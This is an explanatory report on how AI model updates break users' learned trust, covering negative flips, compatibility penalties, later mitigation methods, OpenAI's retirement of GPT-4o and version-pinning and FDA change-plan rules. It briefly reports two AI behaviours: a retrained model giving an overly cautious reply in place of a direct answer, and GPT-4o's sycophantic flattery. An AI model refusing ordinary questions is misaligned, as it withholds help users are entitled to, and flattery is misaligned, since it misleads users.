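An update with a high score can still do harm, because the score does not reflect whether users would catch the new errors. If the 20 new errors had fallen on younger patients whom the old model had judged correctly, the score would still be 97.9%, but the doctor checks those patients and would catch 16 of the errors. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define local compatibility, which counts only the cases that a particular user trusts the model to get right. By this measure the actual update scores 90% for the doctor, since the new model is still right about 180 of those 200 cases. A developer with thousands of users can rarely track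 which cases each one trusts the model on. The practical substitute is to reduce new errors everywhere, since an update with no new errors is compatible with every user's habits.

### How users responded to an update

The researchers tested the effect of updates with the Marvin game, in which players learn when to trust advice from Marvin, an AI. Each player judged 150 objects. Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, and the researchers varied which objects it still got wrong. One group's Marvin kept making errors on the same kind of object, but less often. A second group received a compatible update, which narrowed the errors from, say, blue squares to small blue squares. A third group received an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously judged correctly. The researchers also measured how players did with no update, for comparison.

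Players who got the incompatible update scored lower than players whose Marvin stayed at 80%. The compatible update raised scores. Performance settled again as players learned the new pattern.

The game paid players 4 cents for accepting right advice and deducted 16 for accepting wrong advice, which helps explain why they had more to lose than to gain from the update. A player who knew exactly when the old Marvin failed earned an average of 3.2 cents per object. Knowing exactly when the new Marvin failed would have raised this only to 3.4 cents. But if all the new errors fell on objects the player had learned to trust, and she kept accepting advice on them, her average would fall to 0.2 cents. An incompatible update would do less damage if the penalty for mistakes were smaller.

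Marvin's players saw every result immediately, so they could notice the change quickly. A doctor who waits weeks for outcomes would take longer to adjust. The developer could tell her what has changed, but Bansal and colleagues point out that frequent updates would mean retraining users repeatedly, and that the changes may be too many or too complicated to summarise.

### Ordinary retraining and the penalty for new errors

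To test how compatible ordinary updates are, the researchers trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, as if the developer had collected more data. They repeated this 500 times for each of three datasets and two types of model. The table gives the averages. AUC measures how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

| Model | Prediction | AUC, old to new | Compatibility score |
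|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Failure to repay a loan | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Death in hospital | 0.68 to 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Failure to repay a loan | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Death in hospital | 0.71 to 0.84 | 0.76 |

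AUC rose in every case, but the new models got wrong between a quarter and three fifths of the cases the old models had got right. The lowest score, 0.40, means that the new model kept only 40% of the old model's right answers. If the old model had been right about 70% of patients, the new one would be right about at most 58%. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so it can rise while yes-or-no predictions get worse, for example because the model now predicts death too readily. A developer might recover some of the lost answers just by changing the cut-off for predicting death.

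Ordinary training gives no weight to compatibility, because its loss depends only on the right answer and the new model's confidence. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors, which they call dissonance. If L is the new model's ordinary log-loss on a case, the new loss is

L + λ × L if the old model was right, and L if the old model was wrong.

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much compatibility matters. If λ is 1 and the new model gives the right answer a 50% probability, its loss is 0.69 on a case the old model got wrong and 1.39 on a case the old model got right. Training therefore puts more weight on getting the old model's correct cases right.

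The researchers varied λ and found that they could raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of performance, but further increases reduced performance more. They also tested two penalties that pushed the new model to imitate the old one's predictions, either everywhere or only where the old model was right. Both did worse on all three datasets. The old models were less accurate and their confidence was poorly calibrated, which made them poor targets for imitation.

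### Later methods for compatible updates

Negative flips can appear even when the developer changes almost nothing. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, retrained the language model BERT on the same data with different random seeds. Accuracy hardly changed, but on four language tasks, 2.3% to 4.2% of answers flipped from right to wrong. This is another effect of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues studied.

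The researchers tried two remedies. The first was distillation, in which a model learns to match both the right answers and another model's probabilities. They applied it only to examples on which the new model was making a negative flip, so the new model did not have to copy the old one elsewhere. The second was to train five new models and take a majority vote. The vote averages out accidental differences between training runs and does not use the old model. Voting worked better than distillation when the old and new models had the same design, and worse when the new model was larger. It also requires running five models on every case.

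Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, found a cheaper method for updates that only add training data. The developer continues training from the old model instead of starting afresh, then mixes the parameters of the two versions:

θ = α × θ_old + (1 − α) × θ_new.

An α of 0 gives the new model, and an α of 1 gives the old one. The developer can try many values after training and choose one that keeps the new model's accuracy with fewer flips. The result is a single model, so running it takes no extra computation. The method depends on the two versions being close together. A model trained afresh ended up three times as far from the old one, and mixtures of those two were inaccurate. Interpolation also did not reduce flips on a news-sorting task when the update added a new category.

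Developers often fit a general language model to one task with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and have to train a new adapter when the general model changes. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) trains this new adapter further by comparing its prediction for each token with the right one. If the prediction is correct, training pulls it towards that of the new version without this extra training. If it is wrong, training pulls it towards that of the old version.

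The table compares each method with an ordinary update of the same kind. The BERT results are averages over seven tasks.

| Method | Update | Negative flip rate, ordinary to improved | Accuracy, ordinary to improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | BERT, new random numbers | 4.3% to 3.0% | 84.1% to 85.8% |
| Vote of five models | BERT, new random numbers | 4.3% to 1.9% | 84.1% to 85.4% |
| Distillation | BERT to a larger BERT | 4.6% to 2.9% | 86.1% to 87.3% |
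| Vote of five models | BERT to a larger BERT | 4.6% to 3.6% | 86.1% to 86.7% |
| Weight interpolation | More data, requests to a voice assistant | 3.3% to 1.4% | 83.4% to 83.4% |
| MUSCLE | Llama 1 to Llama 2, choosing how a passage continues | 10.3% to 6.1% | 72.9% to 79.5% |

The Llama result, a reduction of about 40%, is the largest that Echterhoff and colleagues report. Part of it comes from better accuracy, since errors of all kinds fell by 24%. MUSCLE achieved much less when the two versions differed greatly. Microsoft's small model Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, so it made little sense to preserve its behaviour. An ordinary update to Phi 1.5 lost 59% of those right answers. MUSCLE barely reduced that loss, and it lowered the new version's accuracy from 30.0% to 27.0%.

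Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that developers should count changes from one wrong answer to another, which the ordinary flip rate leaves out. A user may have learned to recognise and correct the old mistake, and that habit won't help with a new one.

All these methods reduce flips without eliminating them. Ted Sanders of OpenAI said that preventing regressions for every prompt is impossible, especially if users tuned their prompts to an older model's quirks (quoted in Willison, 2025).

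### Predicting which answers will break

If some flips are unavoidable, a developer could try to detect them as requests arrive and send those requests to the old model. This is easy when the developer knows the pattern. The hospital could use the old readmission model for elderly patients and the new one for everyone else, and together they would make no errors on the 1,000 patients. But the developer usually does not know where the new errors are.

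In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for signals that might warn of regressions when openly available language models are updated. They focused on five updates to models of 7 to 9 billion parameters within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, using multiple-choice, mathematics and programming questions. Some signals measured a single version's uncertainty, while others measured how much the update changed the probabilities the model gave to the same text.

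No signal worked best on every task. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and was usually sufficient on simple mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, changes in probability more often added useful information. The researchers suggest that confidence in a single choice is a good indicator of whether it is right, whereas a long program can look fluent and still contain one mistake that makes it fail. Combining several signals rarely beat using the best single one.

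Difficulty for the old model only partly explained which answers broke. On one multiple-choice test, the old model's low confidence separated broken answers from preserved ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.84 across the five updates. On a programming test, the AUC was between 0.44 and 0.64, close to chance.

Flips are also harder to predict in deployment than in these tests. Sheng and Lu first considered only questions that the old model had answered correctly, which a developer cannot identify without knowing the right answers. On these questions, the new model's confidence predicted multiple-choice flips with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85. When they included every question, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. The new model is also less confident on questions that both versions get wrong, and sending those to the old model does not help.

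The researchers then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This helps only if the flips it repairs outnumber the new model's right answers it loses. The best of the three examples they highlight was an update of Google's Gemma on a programming test, where the fallback caught 29% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, a net gain of three problems out of 164. The researchers chose the signal after seeing the results, so a developer choosing one in advance might gain less. Running both models also adds cost. The experiment shows that a fallback can work, but a developer would need to test it on each update before relying on it.

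### When the manner changes

Many requests to a language model have no single right answer, so a change in how the model responds can disrupt users without producing any negative flips in the usual sense. In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied training that teaches a model to give the responses people prefer, and counted a flip whenever a judge rated the new response worse than the old one. In one of their examples, the original model answered "What are the toughest questions in the world?" with a list, while the retrained model gave an overly cautious reply instead of a direct answer.

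GPT-4 Turbo judged between 20% and 54% of responses to be worse after ordinary preference training, depending on the dataset and training method. FlipGuard adds a penalty for departing from the original model, but only where the new version appears to do worse. This lowered the share of worse responses in all eight comparisons, to between 16% and 32%. Ratings of general quality may still not reflect what a particular user valued in the old responses.

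OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o shows how much the way a company changes models can matter. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Willison (2025) noted that there was no transition period. Users protested immediately, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work "was a mistake".

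*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a study presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o in work or other practical tasks, about 27% described attachment to it as a companion, and 6% described both.

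People who depended on GPT-4o for work had learned its quirks and built prompts and routines around them. Like the doctor, they found that what they had learned no longer applied once the model was replaced. One, who had used it as a partner in a creative business, called losing it without notice a huge blow. For people who were attached to GPT-4o, a more capable replacement did not make up for the loss, and one compared the change to "meeting a new person".

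People were also angry about how the model was replaced. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% made demands about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The share was 51.6% among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed". Posts about loss of choice were not clearly more likely to express grief or attachment. Lai concludes that how a company carries out a change can matter as much as the new model's quality. The data fit that conclusion, but they show only which complaints appeared together, not what caused the protest.

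The study also cannot show how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's users. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and the hashtag attracted people who wanted GPT-4o back. People who preferred GPT-5 or did not notice the change had little reason to use the hashtag.

### Why OpenAI retired GPT-4o, and the case against keeping it

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used (OpenAI, 2026). It also said it had used the feedback from August to improve the personality and creative abilities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had given users controls for qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm.

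Fortune (2026) calculated that even 0.1% could mean about 100,000 daily users of GPT-4o. Some of them objected that GPT-5.2 was a poor substitute, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. Another replacement, GPT-5.1, left ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

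A serious objection to preserving a model's manner is that users may be attached to a fault. Critics had called GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI had already withdrawn one sycophantic update to it in April 2025. Flattery can feel warmer than an honest answer, so a developer who kept everything users liked would keep the flattery too. Methods that imitate an old model carry a similar risk. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that MUSCLE could transfer the old version's biases to the new one, but they did not test whether it does.

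Bansal and colleagues' penalty largely avoids this problem for classifiers because it protects only the old model's correct answers. There is no similar set of correct answers for a model's manner, so a developer has to decide which habits to keep.

The objection is a reason to change the model's behaviour, but not to change it without warning. Platformer argues that people should have at least several months to move from one model to another, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement of GPT-4o, but OpenAI announced the date on 29 January, 15 days in advance.

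### Version pinning and notice periods

Businesses that build on a language model can avoid sudden changes by version pinning, which means naming the exact version their software should use. For example, software that requests the version of OpenAI's GPT-4o dated 6 August 2024 keeps using it when newer versions appear, until OpenAI shuts that version down. People who use ChatGPT directly have less control, although OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes temporary access to some older models for organisations that need time to adapt.

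As of November 2026, OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised versions. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. The company can act faster for safety or legal reasons. It gave GPT-5 six months' notice, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. It gave the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and did not explain the shorter period in the notice.

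OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests through both versions before they switch, and to compare the outputs, speed and cost. Comparing the answers case by case reveals negative flips that can't be seen in average scores. As in tests before release, if there are no flips among about 300 random requests that the old version handles correctly, that is enough to show that fewer than about 1% of such requests will break. It also helps to run the old version twice, because some answers change between runs without any update, and the developer should not blame the new version for those changes.

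Pinning a model version gives users time to prepare for an update, but the pinned model keeps its faults, and its accuracy can still fall as the world changes. A business that skips several versions must also prepare for one large change instead of several small ones, and do so by a fixed deadline.

### Change plans for medical devices

Medical device makers in the United States normally need new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule protects patients from untested updates but also discourages makers from improving a model regularly. Since December 2022, the law has allowed makers to ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. They can then make the planned changes without a new application, provided they follow the agreed method.

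The FDA's final guidance on AI devices, issued in December 2024, sets out three parts for such a plan. The first describes the intended changes, such as retraining the model on images from a new type of scanner. The second explains how the maker will collect data, retrain and test the model, release the update and inform users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will control those risks. Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

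How well a plan protects users depends on its tests. The new readmission model would pass a test that required only higher average accuracy, because its average rose from 95% to 98%. It would fail a test that also required accuracy to hold steady in every age group, because its accuracy on elderly patients fell from 100% to 90%. A maker could also limit negative flips, the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and set a stricter limit for cases that doctors usually don't check.
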